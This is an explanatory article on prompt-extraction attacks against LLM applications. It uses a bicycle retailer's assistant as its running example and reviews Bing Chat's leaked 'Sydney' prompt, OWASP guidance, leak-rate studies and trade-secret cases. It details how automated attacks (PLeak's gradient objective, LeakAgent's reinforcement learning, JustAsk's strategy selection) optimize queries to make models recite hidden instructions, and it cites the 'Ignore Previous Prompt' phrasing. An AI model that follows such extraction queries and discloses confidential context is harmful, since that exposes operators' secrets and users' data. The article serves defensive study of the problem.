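# Extracting Hidden System Prompts and Context from Language Models with Optimized Inputs

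## Hidden context and how it can be read out

A large language model is a program that continues a given text. When a company builds a product on such a model, its software adds other text around each user's message, such as instructions from the developer, passages from company documents, and notes from earlier conversations. The *context* is all the text the model receives for one request. *Hidden context* is any part of it that the developer does not intend the user to see. An *extraction attack* is an attempt to recover hidden context, either from the model or from data the company has derived from that context.

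In the simplest form of this attack, a customer types a message into the normal chat window and the model includes the confidential text in its answer. The customer doesn't need to break into the system.

### One request, from message to answer

Suppose a customer logs in to a bicycle retailer's customer-service assistant and types, "My order is late. Can I get some money back?" The retailer's software begins the model's input with the *system prompt*, which contains the developer's instructions. The instructions set a tone of voice, let the assistant offer up to £40 in compensation without a manager's approval, and forbid it to disclose these rules. The software then adds descriptions of the tools the model may call, such as a function that looks up an order by its number. After that it adds memory, in this case a note that the customer complained in March and accepted a voucher.

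The software also searches the retailer's files for passages relevant to the question and adds the best three to the context, a technique called *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). Two come from the public delivery policy, and the third comes from an internal memo about a courier that the retailer is about to drop. The software adds the customer's ten-word question last.

All of this becomes one sequence of *tokens*, the words and fragments of words on which the model operates. From that sequence the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the calculation. For an answer made of tokens a1 to an, the probability is therefore a product:

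P(answer | context) = P(a1 | context) × P(a2 | context, a1) × … × P(an | context, a1, …, an−1)

Each factor in the reply's probability is conditioned on the £40 limit and the courier memo, since otherwise they could not affect the answer. A reply that recites the system prompt word for word is one possible continuation, and the customer's message can raise or lower its probability.

### Why role labels do not restrict access

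The software marks where each part of the context begins. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how tags divide the token stream into ranked roles such as system, user and tool output. System instructions outrank the user's message, and the model should treat tool output as information rather than instructions. Developers train models to respect this ranking, and it influences their behaviour, so the retailer's assistant may well decline if a customer bluntly asks for its instructions.

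Rank is weaker than access control, though. A database that enforces permissions never releases a record to someone without the right to it, but the model has already received the memo, and the label on the memo is just more tokens. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, because internally they only ever predict the next token. Training a model to favour instructions, or marking passages as data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. In David C's view, such measures lower the risk but may never remove it.

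Ye and colleagues found that the tags can matter little. They trained a simple classifier to recognise roles from a model's internal activations, using identical web text wrapped in different tags so that it could learn only from the tags. They then tested it on an ordinary conversation about gardening. On average, the classifier put the probability that the model's own reasoning was reasoning at 85% with correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the entire conversation wrapped in user tags, so the writing style had outweighed the label. This case study used one open model, gpt-oss-20b, though tests on other models suggested the same thing. The work was about authority rather than secrecy, but it bears on secrecy because a rule against disclosure works only as long as the model treats it as outranking the request.

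### Extraction, injection and jailbreaking

Writers often use the terms *prompt injection*, *jailbreaking* and *extraction* loosely. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, defines prompt injection as overriding the developer's instructions with user input. It distinguishes this from jailbreaking, which can happen without any developer instructions. A jailbreak gets a model to produce something its makers trained it to withhold. Extraction covers any method of obtaining the hidden text.

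At the bicycle shop, a customer who gets the assistant to print the £40 rule has carried out an extraction. A tyre maker that hides a command in a product page to make the assistant recommend its tyres has carried out an injection. One attack can be both, and the US standards institute NIST (2025) includes such a case in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, where a third party plants instructions in a document to steal another user's information from the context. So screening incoming documents for planted commands addresses one route to the hidden text, but it doesn't stop a customer from extracting the text by typing a question.

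### What the attacker may hold

How much an attacker can recover depends heavily on their access to the model. The usual starting point is *black-box access*, where the attacker can send messages and read answers but can't see the model's weights (the numbers set in training) or the probabilities it assigns to tokens. NIST notes that the level of query access varies. Some services also return token probabilities, which can carry information about the context that the visible answer leaves out.

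Two other kinds of access concern data outside the context. To make its files searchable, the retailer converts each passage into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, so the software can embed the customer's question and fetch the passages whose embeddings are closest to it. Someone who steals the index of embeddings can try to turn the numbers back into text, which is called *embedding inversion*.

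*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller, often private, dataset. If the retailer fine-tunes on old customer emails, traces of them may persist in the weights, and anyone who can query the model may be able to extract some of them. This data is also harder to remove than text in a system prompt. The retailer can delete a line from the prompt, and the next request will not contain it. Removing a record from a trained model requires either retraining from a point before the record was added or applying an approximate update, which, according to NIST, takes less computation but gives weaker privacy.

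| What the attacker holds | At the bicycle retailer | What it opens up |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box access | A customer account | Whatever the answers disclose or imply |
| Token probabilities | A programming interface that returns them | Evidence about hidden text that the answer omits |
| Weights | A copy of the model behind the assistant | Unlimited rehearsal offline, and a search for fine-tuning data |
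| Stored embeddings | A copy of the search index | Attempts to rebuild documents without touching the assistant |
| A position in the infrastructure | A view of servers, logs or network traffic | The context itself, or traces of it in timing and message sizes |

A copy of the weights does not include the system prompt, because the software supplies it with every request. The last row covers software faults as well as spies. OSV's *Open WebUI Exposes System Prompt to Regular User [Non-Admin]* (2026), a security advisory on a popular interface for running models, reports that the program sent the administrator's system prompt to every ordinary user who logged in, as part of a routine web request. Training the model not to reveal its prompt could not have prevented this leak, because the model was not involved.

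### Searching for the input automatically

An attacker can write messages by hand and read the model's answers. *Adversarial optimization* instead searches automatically for an input that maximizes some measure of success, such as the share of a system prompt that the answer reproduces. The resulting message is an *optimized query*. Answers from a real target are hard to score because the attacker does not know the hidden text, but attackers can plant sample prompts in a model of their own and compare its answers with those prompts.

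In gradient search, an attacker uses the model's weights to calculate how changes to a message's tokens would alter the score, and improves the message step by step. The weights of a commercial target are usually unavailable, so the attacker runs the search on a *substitute model* and hopes for *transfer*, meaning that the finished query also works on the target. PLeak, an attack on system prompts, uses this approach. *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model* (2024), a survey, explains that some transfer can be expected because open and closed models share the same basic transformer architecture and so resemble one another to some degree.

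*Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) describes attacks on customized versions of ChatGPT. The researchers tried gradient-based search, but its output was often too incoherent for the target models to interpret. They wrote all their working queries by hand, which they said limited how far their method could scale.

In reinforcement learning, the attacker trains a second model to write queries and rewards it whenever a query recovers more text. In search by an agent, a language model reads the target's replies and revises its next message. HouYi, an early framework described in the 2024 survey, works similarly. It generates malicious prompts and has GPT-3.5 analyse them until one succeeds. Both approaches produce fluent language and can work with black-box access. When run against the live target, they also leave a trail of failed attempts, which is partly why David C recommends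 logging. A gradient search on a substitute model leaves no trail at the target until the attacker sends the finished query.

### The first disclosures

People extracted prompts by hand before anyone automated the process. In September 2022, the data scientist Riley Goodside showed that a short command could make GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, ignore its instructions, and the programmer Simon Willison named the weakness prompt injection. The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"* reports that the blogger Shawn Wang used the same method to expose the prompts of Notion's writing assistant.

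In November 2022, Perez and Ribeiro's *Ignore Previous Prompt* tested two attacks on GPT-3, using 35 application prompts from OpenAI's public examples. Goal hijacking, which makes the model print a string of the attacker's choosing, succeeded in up to 58.6% of cases in their main comparison. Prompt leaking, which makes it print the application's own instructions, succeeded in up to 23.6%. Models have changed so much since then that the variation between phrasings matters more today than the highest success rates. Of three handwritten phrasings for leaking, the worst worked 2.9% of the time and the best about eight times as often, although all three were used to extract the same instructions. A refusal in response to one phrasing is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep its instructions hidden.

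Prompt extraction drew wider attention with Microsoft's Bing Chat, announced on 7 February 2023. The next day, Stanford student Kevin Liu got the chatbot to write out its initial instructions, according to Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023). The instructions included the chatbot's codename, "Sydney", and a rule against disclosing it to users. Another passage, which Willison (2023) reproduced, directed the chatbot to refuse any request for its rules on the grounds that they were "confidential and permanent".

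Language models can invent plausible instructions, so at first nobody outside Microsoft could be sure that the text was real. A second student, Marvin von Hagen, obtained the same list by a different method a day after Liu, which made invention unlikely. Microsoft confirmed on 14 February that the prompt was genuine. Liu's original message had stopped working by then, but he had already found another that worked.

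### From "system prompt leakage" to "hidden context exposure"

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, included system prompt leakage in its 2025 top ten for language-model applications. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* says developers should treat the system prompt neither as a secret nor as a security control. It places the fault in storing a database password in the prompt, or in relying on a language model to enforce user permissions, rather than in the leak itself. OWASP adds that users can work out many of the prompt's restrictions just by using the application, even if they never see the exact wording.

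This advice is sound for passwords, but it helps less when a company's instructions are themselves valuable. NIST lists the careful engineering that goes into prompts as one reason attackers steal them.

OWASP (2026) released the next edition of the list in August 2026, renaming the entry "Hidden Context Exposure" and moving it from seventh place to eighth. The entry now covers tool descriptions, retrieved policy text and developer instructions of every kind, as well as more ways of exposing them. As the training firm SecureFlag paraphrases it in *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, an attacker may extract, infer or reconstruct the hidden context, so a model can expose it without ever repeating a line verbatim. In one of SecureFlag's scenarios, the attacker learns only the names and parameters of the model's tools, which provide concrete targets for the next attempt. Severity ranges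 from informational to critical, depending on what the context holds and how far the application relies on its secrecy.

The lower rank is weak evidence that the danger has shrunk. According to the security vendor Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), practitioners' votes made up three-quarters of the ranking's weight, and 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases made up the rest. Such databases suit faults that have a version number and a fix, like the one in Open WebUI, so a chatbot that recites its instructions to a curious customer probably never appears in them.

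The 2026 text, as Invicti quotes it, advises practitioners to design systems "under the assumption that hidden context is discoverable". For the bicycle retailer, this means the payment system, not a sentence in the prompt, has to stop refunds above £40, and the courier memo should not be in an index that is searched to answer customers' questions.

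## Deciding what has to stay confidential

A developer who assumes that users can discover hidden context still has to work out how much the disclosure of each line would matter. A customer could post some of the bicycle retailer's context online without embarrassing anyone, but other parts might let a stranger spend the retailer's money. For each item, the developer should ask what a stranger could do with it and whether the company could undo the damage.

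Leaked credentials, such as passwords and API keys (codes that identify one program to another), do the quickest harm. Anyone who copies a working key can use it immediately without the assistant, though the owner can cancel it. A leak of personal data, such as a customer's home address or medical history, is permanent, even when most readers have no use for the data. The harm from leaking a private document depends on its content and often fades. The courier memo, for example, is dangerous only until the retailer drops the courier.

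Business logic, meaning the rules and procedures the assistant follows, is harder to judge. OWASP gives the example of a bank chatbot whose system prompt states a daily transaction limit of $5,000. As with the retailer's £40 rule, the limit will hold after a leak only if a system outside the model enforces it. OWASP also advises developers to leave database names, user roles and permission structures out of the prompt, because these details help an attacker plan. For instance, an attacker who knows what type of database a tool uses can choose an attack to suit it.

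Safety rules specify what the model should refuse. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker extracts a system prompt that bans offensive content, external links and code execution, then uses prompt injection to bypass those bans. Keeping instructions on tone and format confidential matters least, since their effect is already visible in every answer.

### What 1,200 applications gave away

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, measured how often system prompts leak in practice. They chose 200 applications, varied in popularity, function and subject, from each of six platforms where developers publish assistants: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, and the agent platforms of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Applications on the GPT Store and Poe mostly consist of a system prompt on top of a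 model, while the other four platforms also support tools and multi-step workflows.

The researchers collected handwritten queries from open-source security communities instead of searching for new attacks. An automated pipeline sent each query to each application ten times, because a model's answers vary between attempts.

As with Bing Chat, they then had to establish that the output was the real prompt. When they could find the developer's contact details, they asked the developer. Otherwise, they required the same query to produce text with a consistent meaning in at least seven of the ten attempts, and two researchers had to check the logs separately and confirm the leak. Consistency is weaker evidence than a developer's confirmation because a model could invent similar generic instructions seven times, particularly for an application whose purpose is obvious from its name. The count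 of leaks could therefore be too high. It could also be too low, because an attacker needs only one successful attempt and the rule discards real leaks that appeared in only a few.

Of 1,200 applications, 1,064 (about 89%) leaked, with rates ranging from 81% to 93.5% across platforms. Yang and colleagues replaced the platforms' names with letters, so readers can't use these figures to choose between vendors.

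About 52% of the leaking applications already had an instruction in the prompt not to reveal it. That figure alone doesn't show how much such instructions help, because it leaves out the 136 applications with no confirmed leak. But even if all 136 had the instruction, about 80% of the applications with one would still have leaked. Yang and colleagues attribute these leaks to the model's attention drifting from the instruction towards the attacker's message.

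The researchers also sorted the leaked prompts by content:

| What the leaked prompt contained | Share of leaking applications | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Functional logic: the task and its operating rules | 100% | 1,064 |
| Workflow details, such as how the application calls its tools | 5.1% | 54 |
| Knowledge base content, including private documents | 4.7% | 50 |
| The developer's personal details, such as a phone number or home address | 2.9% | 31 |
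| Access secrets, such as API keys and private server addresses | 1.6% | 17 |
| Sensitive internal instructions, such as rules for resisting jailbreaks | 0.8% | 9 |

The worst leaks were rare, and the developers could have avoided them. In a popular travel-planning application, the developer pasted a key for the mapping service Amap into the system prompt so the model could plan routes. Anyone who extracted the prompt could make requests at the developer's expense. The developer could have stored the key in the software that calls Amap, so that the model never received it.

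All six platforms acknowledged the researchers' reports. Alibaba and Baidu classed the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities, and the other four assigned no severity. OpenAI's public policy is that model safety issues fit poorly into a bug bounty programme because they are not separate bugs that someone can fix directly. That is a fair description, but it means developers on these platforms cannot count on a fix.

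Many applications therefore leak without any adversarial optimization. Automatic search matters most for the minority that withstand messages anyone can copy from a public forum, so developers should try those messages first. However, these rates come from public applications on shared platforms, and a company that runs its own assistant and screens the answers may leak less.

### Arguments for and against secrecy

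Many developers regard their prompts as intellectual property. A small company that builds on a rented model may own little else of value, since its competitors can rent the same model. Yang and colleagues judged that every leaked prompt in their results contained enough of the application's logic for an attacker to reconstruct or clone the application.

The safety argument is that a list of refusal conditions helps an attacker design a message that avoids them. Yang and colleagues make this argument about the jailbreak rules they found, most of which were on a single platform. The argument is plausible, but they don't measure how much easier the attacks become, and OWASP's scenario is hypothetical.

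Anthropic's practice, however, is some evidence that safety rules don't have to stay confidential. The company publishes the system prompts for its Claude chat applications, including the safety rules. In April 2026, Willison (2026) compared the prompts for two successive models and found a much longer section on child safety in the newer one. It includes a rule that once Claude has refused a request for child safety reasons, it must treat every later request in the conversation with extreme caution. Anthropic evidently expects this rule to work even when the people it is aimed at can read it.

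Users also have an interest in knowing what a company has told its model to do. On 14 May 2025, someone at xAI made an unauthorized change to the prompt of the Grok bot on the social network X. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* reports that the company responded by tightening its review of changes and publishing the prompts. Without access to the prompt, a user can't tell whether an odd political answer comes from the model's training or from a line an employee recently added. xAI's stated reason for openness, quoted by Willison, was that "users should be able to see" what the company asks of Grok.

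Publishing a system prompt only helps if the published text is the text in use. When Grok produced antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI blamed them partly on a line in the system prompt, but Willison found no such line in the prompts the company had published up to then. He called its manual process for updating them inadequate. In September 2026 the company's GitHub page, now under the name SpaceXAI, showed that the prompts were last updated on 18 November 2025, although a new flagship, Grok 4.6, had been released on 12 August 2026 (Tech Dev Notes, 2026). The prompts are still public, but they are poor evidence of what Grok receives today.

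Anthropic has kept its prompts more current, though it publishes only part of what its models receive. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that for current models the company publishes one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off. It doesn't publish the versions for other chats, and the published updates don't apply to Claude's API. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, adds that the prompts for Claude Code and Claude Cowork are missing too. The tool descriptions are also unpublished, but Claude listed them when Willison asked, so a text that a company hasn't published is not necessarily one it has tried to protect.

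Most companies publish less. The Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of the non-profit's safety assessment of AI companies, found that only two of eight developers, Anthropic and xAI, published the prompts of their main systems. The other six were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to include the system prompt in a report on each model, but that report goes to regulators. By April 2026 Willison was calling Anthropic the only major lab that published the prompts of its chat products.

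Practice can also vary within a company. OpenAI keeps the instructions for its coding agent, Codex, in a public repository. Willison found a rule there against mentioning goblins, raccoons or pigeons unless clearly relevant.

When a company doesn't publish its prompt, other people often do. *System Prompts Leaks*, a continuously updated public collection, includes the purported full instructions for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, among others. OWASP's entry on prompt leakage links to several more collections. Readers usually can't check these copies against an official text, so any of them may contain errors or inventions. Still, the operator of a well-known assistant should expect its prompt to appear in such a collection eventually.

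### OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical

A company might hope that trade secret law will protect its prompt. Under US federal law, a trade secret is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret and that others cannot easily discover by proper means. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes an AI assistant for doctors, asked a federal court in Massachusetts to treat its system prompt as a trade secret.

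The defendant was Pathway Medical, a Canadian competitor of OpenEvidence. Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025) reports the central allegations that Pathway impersonated a Florida medical provider to get past restrictions on who could use the assistant, then carried out dozens of prompt injection attacks. OpenEvidence, which called the prompt its "crown jewels", alleges in its complaint that one of Pathway's founders wanted all of it, including the worked examples.

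Pathway moved to dismiss in June 2025. According to JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm*, Pathway argued that OpenEvidence had not alleged access to any nonpublic information, and that querying a public interface is lawful reverse engineering. Rutledge (2025) says it is unclear whether confidential details can still qualify as a trade secret if a model freely outputs them.

OpenEvidence withdrew the suit in October 2025, before the court had ruled and after another competitor, Doximity, bought Pathway. It kept the right to file again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence planned to pursue the same allegations in a separate case against Doximity. Hughes (2026), in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, reported a settlement of that case on 20 October 2026. Gershenson and Pope (2026) write in *Trade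 Secrets 2026* that the Pathway case left open whether a prompt that users can coax out of a model is "readily ascertainable" and which protective measures count as reasonable.

A developer therefore can't count on trade-secret law to remedy a leak. A future defendant could also cite Yang and colleagues to argue that an instruction not to reveal the prompt is hardly a reasonable measure, since so many applications that include one leak anyway. Terms of service may protect the developer better, because a claim for breach depends on what the user agreed to. OpenEvidence brought such a claim against a third competitor, Veracity Health, but Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reports that this case settled too. A contract with one user also doesn't bind everyone else who reads the prompt once it is online.

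### Sorting the retailer's context

The bicycle retailer might sort the items as follows. The table includes a few that a hurried developer could easily add to the assistant described earlier.

| Item | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tone of voice and answer format | May leak | Customers see the effect in every reply |
| Passages from the delivery policy | May leak | Already public |
| A rule to refuse advice on brake repairs | May leak | It still works when customers know about it |
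| The £40 compensation limit | Should not leak | Customers would all ask for the maximum |
| Descriptions of the order-lookup tool | Should not leak | They help an attacker plan, but grant no access |
| The note about the customer's March complaint | Should not leak to anyone else | It is personal data, though this customer already knows the facts |
| The courier memo | Must never be there | It does serious harm and answers no customer's question |
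| A key to the order or payment system | Must never be there | Anyone who copies it can use it |
| Other customers' records | Must never be there | The retailer can't undo the disclosure |
| The signs by which staff spot false claims of non-delivery | Must never be there | They stop working once dishonest customers know them |

The brake rule and the fraud signs both tell the assistant what to refuse, but only the fraud signs need to stay confidential, because a customer who knows them can write a claim that avoids them. Customers gain very little from knowing the brake rule. The retailer should run the fraud check in separate software and pass the assistant only the result.

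"Should not leak" means that the retailer would rather keep the item private but has worked out what a leak would cost and can afford it. Suppose it handles 1,000 complaints about late orders a month and pays an average of £15 for each. If the £40 limit became public and every customer then asked for and got the full amount, the leak would cost 1,000 × (£40 − £15) = £25,000 a month until the retailer changed the rule. A check in the payment system would not prevent this, because every payment would be within the limit. If the retailer cannot afford £25,000 a month, it should take the limit out of the prompt and let other software calculate each offer.

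## Queries optimized to reveal a system prompt

If a leak of the £40 limit could cost the bicycle retailer £25,000 a month, the retailer needs to know how easily an attacker could extract that limit. A few typed sentences are often enough, so an automatic search is only worth running if it recovers prompts that a plain request does not.

### The handwritten baseline

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, measured how well plain requests could extract hidden prompts. They wrote five queries that asked for the hidden text in different ways and had GPT-4 paraphrase them into 100 more. They then tested 11 models, from the small Alpaca-7B to GPT-4, with 853 known prompts from three collections. These models are now several generations old, so the results are out of date, but later researchers still compare new attacks with these queries.

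The researchers counted a prompt as approximately recovered when at least 90% of its tokens appeared, in order, in the attacker's best guess. By that measure they recovered 68% of prompts from Alpaca-7B, 86% from GPT-4 and 95% from the largest Llama-2 chat model. Attacking one prompt on GPT-4 cost less than a dollar. Llama-2 chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 leaked their prompts even though all three mark the boundary between the system prompt and the user's message.

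An attacker with a hundred answers still has to decide which one to believe. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to estimate how much of the real prompt each answer contained, based on how well it agreed with the others. The model's confident estimates were right about 80% of the time on Alpaca-7B and more than 90% of the time on the other models they report results for.

None of these prompts told the model to keep them secret, so the figures apply to undefended applications. The researchers also used adjusted queries to get consistent text from four commercial products: Bard, Bing Chat, ChatGPT and Claude 3. They could check the Claude text because a version of that prompt was already public. The extracted text lacked three sentences from the public version and had one extra, differences the researchers thought could reflect an update in the meantime.

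### What PLeak searches for

In *PLEAK*, Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) search for a query instead of writing one by hand, and they describe this as the first automated attack of its kind. The attacker collects sample system prompts, puts each one into a substitute model, and looks for a single query that makes the model repeat whichever prompt it was given. A query that works on all the samples may also work on a prompt the attacker has never seen.

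Take a sample prompt e, made of tokens e1 to en, and a candidate query q. The probability that the model answers by repeating the prompt perfectly is a product, like the probability of any other answer:

P(e | e, q) = P(e1 | e, q) × P(e2 | e, q, e1) × … × P(en | e, q, e1, …, en−1)

The prompt appears on both sides of the bar because the model has it in the context and must also produce it as output. The search then minimizes the mean negative log-likelihood, a figure that falls as perfect repetition becomes more likely:

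loss(q) = average over the sample prompts of −(1/n) × ln P(e | e, q)

Suppose a sample prompt has three tokens and, under some candidate query, the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The probability that the model repeats the prompt perfectly is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. Its negative logarithm is about 1.02, and dividing by three tokens gives a loss of about 0.34. If changing one word of the query raises the last token's probability from 0.5 to 0.8, the probability of perfect repetition rises to 0.576 and the loss falls to about 0.18, so the search keeps the change. Dividing by the number of tokens stops the longest samples from dominating the average.

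Exact repetition is a stricter goal than a jailbreak, because a jailbreak succeeds with any text that has the forbidden meaning, while extraction has only one right answer. Each additional token is another chance for an error. If the software samples each token according to its probability, the tokens need a typical probability of 0.993 for the model to reproduce a 97-token prompt exactly about half the time. At the same probability per token, the model would reproduce a 4,000-token prompt exactly less than once in a trillion attempts.

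These figures are a worst case for the attacker, because the target's software can also search for the most probable answer overall. In one of Hui and colleagues' tests, PLeak exactly recovered 97% of prompts when the software did this, and 56% when it drew tokens at random.

Existing jailbreak methods may have adapted badly because the goal is so strict. Hui and colleagues tested two of them, GCG and AutoDAN, with the new objective. Both did well on at least some models when the prompts came from a collection of role descriptions that follow a similar pattern, but they did poorly in most other cases.

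PLeak first searches for a query that draws out the first few tokens of each sample prompt, then lengthens the target step by step until it covers the full prompt. The opening matters because the figures 0.8 and 0.5 in the three-token example assume that the model has already produced the right beginning, and they don't apply if it opens with a refusal. Once a model has started to recite the prompt, it tends to carry on, because it works by continuing text. Starting with a short target also makes the search manageable. A ten-token query drawn from a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens has about 6 × 10^44 possible forms, and a search that targets the whole prompt at once can easily settle on a mediocre query.

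Once the search is over, the attacker sends several optimized queries to the real application and keeps the longest passage that two answers have in common. This works because the hidden prompt stays the same, while greetings, comments and invented rules usually differ between answers. In a test on real applications, the answer to a single query contained the whole prompt 60% of the time, but only 42% of the reconstructions matched it exactly. With several queries, these figures rose to 72% and 68%, so comparing answers helped most by removing surplus text.

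### What PLeak recovered

Hui and colleagues tested PLeak on five collections of prompts and five open models: GPT-J, OPT, Falcon, LLaMA-2 and Vicuna. On average, PLeak reconstructed about 82% of prompts word for word (a mean exact match of 0.823), with rates from 33% to 100% across the 25 combinations of collection and model.

On average, PLeak recovered about 94% of prompts exactly from OPT and 72% from Vicuna, while Zhang and colleagues' handwritten queries recovered almost none from OPT and about 25% from Vicuna. Hui and colleagues explain that Vicuna could follow a handwritten request because its developers had fine-tuned it on user conversations. Much of PLeak's lead in these experiments therefore came from models that were bad at following instructions, and almost nobody builds products on such models today.

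The second test used 50 applications on Poe. PLeak reconstructed 68% of their system prompts exactly, compared with 20% for Zhang and colleagues' queries, 2% for Perez and Ribeiro's, and 18% (AutoDAN) and 8% (GCG) for the adapted jailbreak optimizers. The researchers had optimized PLeak's queries on LLaMA-2 without knowing which models the applications used, so the test also measured how well the queries transferred across models.

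PLeak's best-known result, from tests on Poe, shows that its optimized queries worked when combined with an extra step intended to get answers past output filters, but it gives little reason to think that the optimization made the difference. PLeak's output contained the full prompt in 72% of cases, and the researchers credit the extra step with around 50 percentage points of that. Without it, PLeak would have been at about 22%, compared with 24% for Zhang and colleagues' queries and 26% for AutoDAN. The researchers describe no such step for the rival methods.

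The applications were also easy targets in two respects. To be able to check their results, Hui and colleagues chose applications whose developers had made the prompts public, and a developer who publishes a prompt has no reason to tell the model to hide it. They report, however, that PLeak did equally well on an application of their own whether its prompt was public or private. The prompts were also short, averaging about 97 tokens. In a separate laboratory test, accuracy fell as the researchers lengthened the prompts by adding worked examples.

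### How well optimized queries transfer

An attacker who optimizes a query on a substitute model assumes that the target model resembles the substitute and that the target's prompt resembles the sample prompts. Hui and colleagues tested both assumptions. Among four of their open models, a query optimized on one model extracted the full prompt from another between 63% and 100% of the time. Queries optimized on LLaMA-2 transferred best, succeeding at least 92% of the time on each of the other three.

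The choice of samples mattered more. A query optimized on prompts about film reviews recovered 99.5% of prompts about financial news, because both collections consist of an instruction followed by a few worked examples. A query optimized on bare questions about social situations recovered only 23% of the film-review prompts. The samples therefore need to share the target prompt's structure, but not its subject. A public collection of one-paragraph chatbot roles would be a poor match for the retailer's prompt, which includes tool descriptions and compensation rules. Companies' real prompts, which now also circulate in public collections, would be a better match.

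PLeak has worked poorly on later models. In *LeakAgent*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran it on Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B and scored the answers from 0 to 1 for similarity to the true prompt. PLeak scored about 0.1, even though its search had full access to these models, while handwritten queries scored between 0.45 and 0.71. In a test on 12 popular applications in OpenAI's GPT Store, PLeak queries optimized on Llama 3.1 succeeded on two applications and handwritten queries succeeded on nine.

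Nie and colleagues attribute the drop to the newer models. They were presenting a rival method and may not have tuned PLeak as carefully as its inventors would have. Still, the gap is wide and fits the earlier pattern. Plain requests work better on models that follow instructions better, so PLeak's advantage shrinks or disappears.

### LeakAgent: learning from partial success

Nie and colleagues' own attack needs no gradients from the target model. They used reinforcement learning to train an open model with eight billion parameters to write queries. During training, the attacker accesses the target model through its normal API, gives it a sample system prompt and sends it a query. The attacker then rewards the query-writing model according to how much of the sample prompt the target's response reveals. This requires only black-box access, but the attacker must know or guess which model the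 target application uses.

LeakAgent rewards partial recovery of the prompt because, if only perfect recovery counted, nearly every early attempt would score zero and training would amount to random guessing. An answer scores higher the fewer words someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn its closest passage into the real prompt. LeakAgent also gives a smaller bonus to successful queries that differ from earlier ones, so that training doesn't settle on a single phrasing.

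The researchers trained on 88 prompts and tested on another 58. The table shows the average similarity to the true prompt, using the best of several answers for each prompt. PromptFuzz is an earlier automated method that varies a set of starting queries and keeps the variants that work.

| Target model | Handwritten queries | PromptFuzz | LeakAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
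| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

LeakAgent scored twice as high as handwritten queries on GPT-4o mini, the model where handwritten queries extracted the least. On Claude 3 Haiku, LeakAgent and the other methods gained almost nothing over handwritten queries, so an attacker can't assume that more search will always extract more text.

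Queries optimized on open models again worked less well on closed ones. When the researchers moved queries from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o without retraining, similarity fell by 38% on average across the automated methods and by 26% for LeakAgent. Similarity fell by only about 14% on average when queries optimized on closed models were moved to open ones. An attacker who can afford the fees does better to train against the commercial model.

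LeakAgent also succeeded on all 12 GPT Store applications, but that result deserves less weight than those in the table. Only the developers' teams knew the real prompts, so outside researchers judged whether each extracted text was related to its application, and a plausible made-up prompt could pass that test. Nie and colleagues add that the training is unstable and that some runs fail outright, depending on the random starting point.

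### JustAsk: choosing among known strategies

In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a coding agent, a language model that can run programs and act over many steps, to extract system prompts. Their system, JustAsk, has a fixed list of 28 strategies that the researchers wrote by hand. Half use a single message and half unfold over a conversation. The agent learns which strategies to use on a particular target. It ranks each strategy by its success rate so far plus a bonus that shrinks the more often the agent has tried it, so an early failure doesn't permanently rule out a strategy.

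In January 2026, JustAsk was tested on 41 models, 12 of them closed, and reportedly succeeded on every one. For most of these models, the true prompt was not available for comparison, so success meant that repeated attempts produced similar text. A single direct request was enough for 33 of the 41. The other eight, mostly OpenAI's GPT models, required a longer conversation.

Only one model, Grok, revealed its prompt verbatim. Another 12 gave detailed descriptions with specific rules. The remaining 28, or 68% of the total, gave little beyond a name and general commitments to being helpful, honest and harmless.

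The 100% success rate should not worry a developer much, because some of these models may have had no system prompt to reveal. Zheng and colleagues reached them through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many companies' APIs, and a model accessed that way may receive no instructions from its maker. For instance, the prompts that Anthropic publishes for its chat applications don't apply to its API. A model with an empty system prompt can still describe the behaviour it learned in training. Eleven of the 41 models also named the wrong company as their developer, which is hard to explain if they were reading from instructions that the right company had written.

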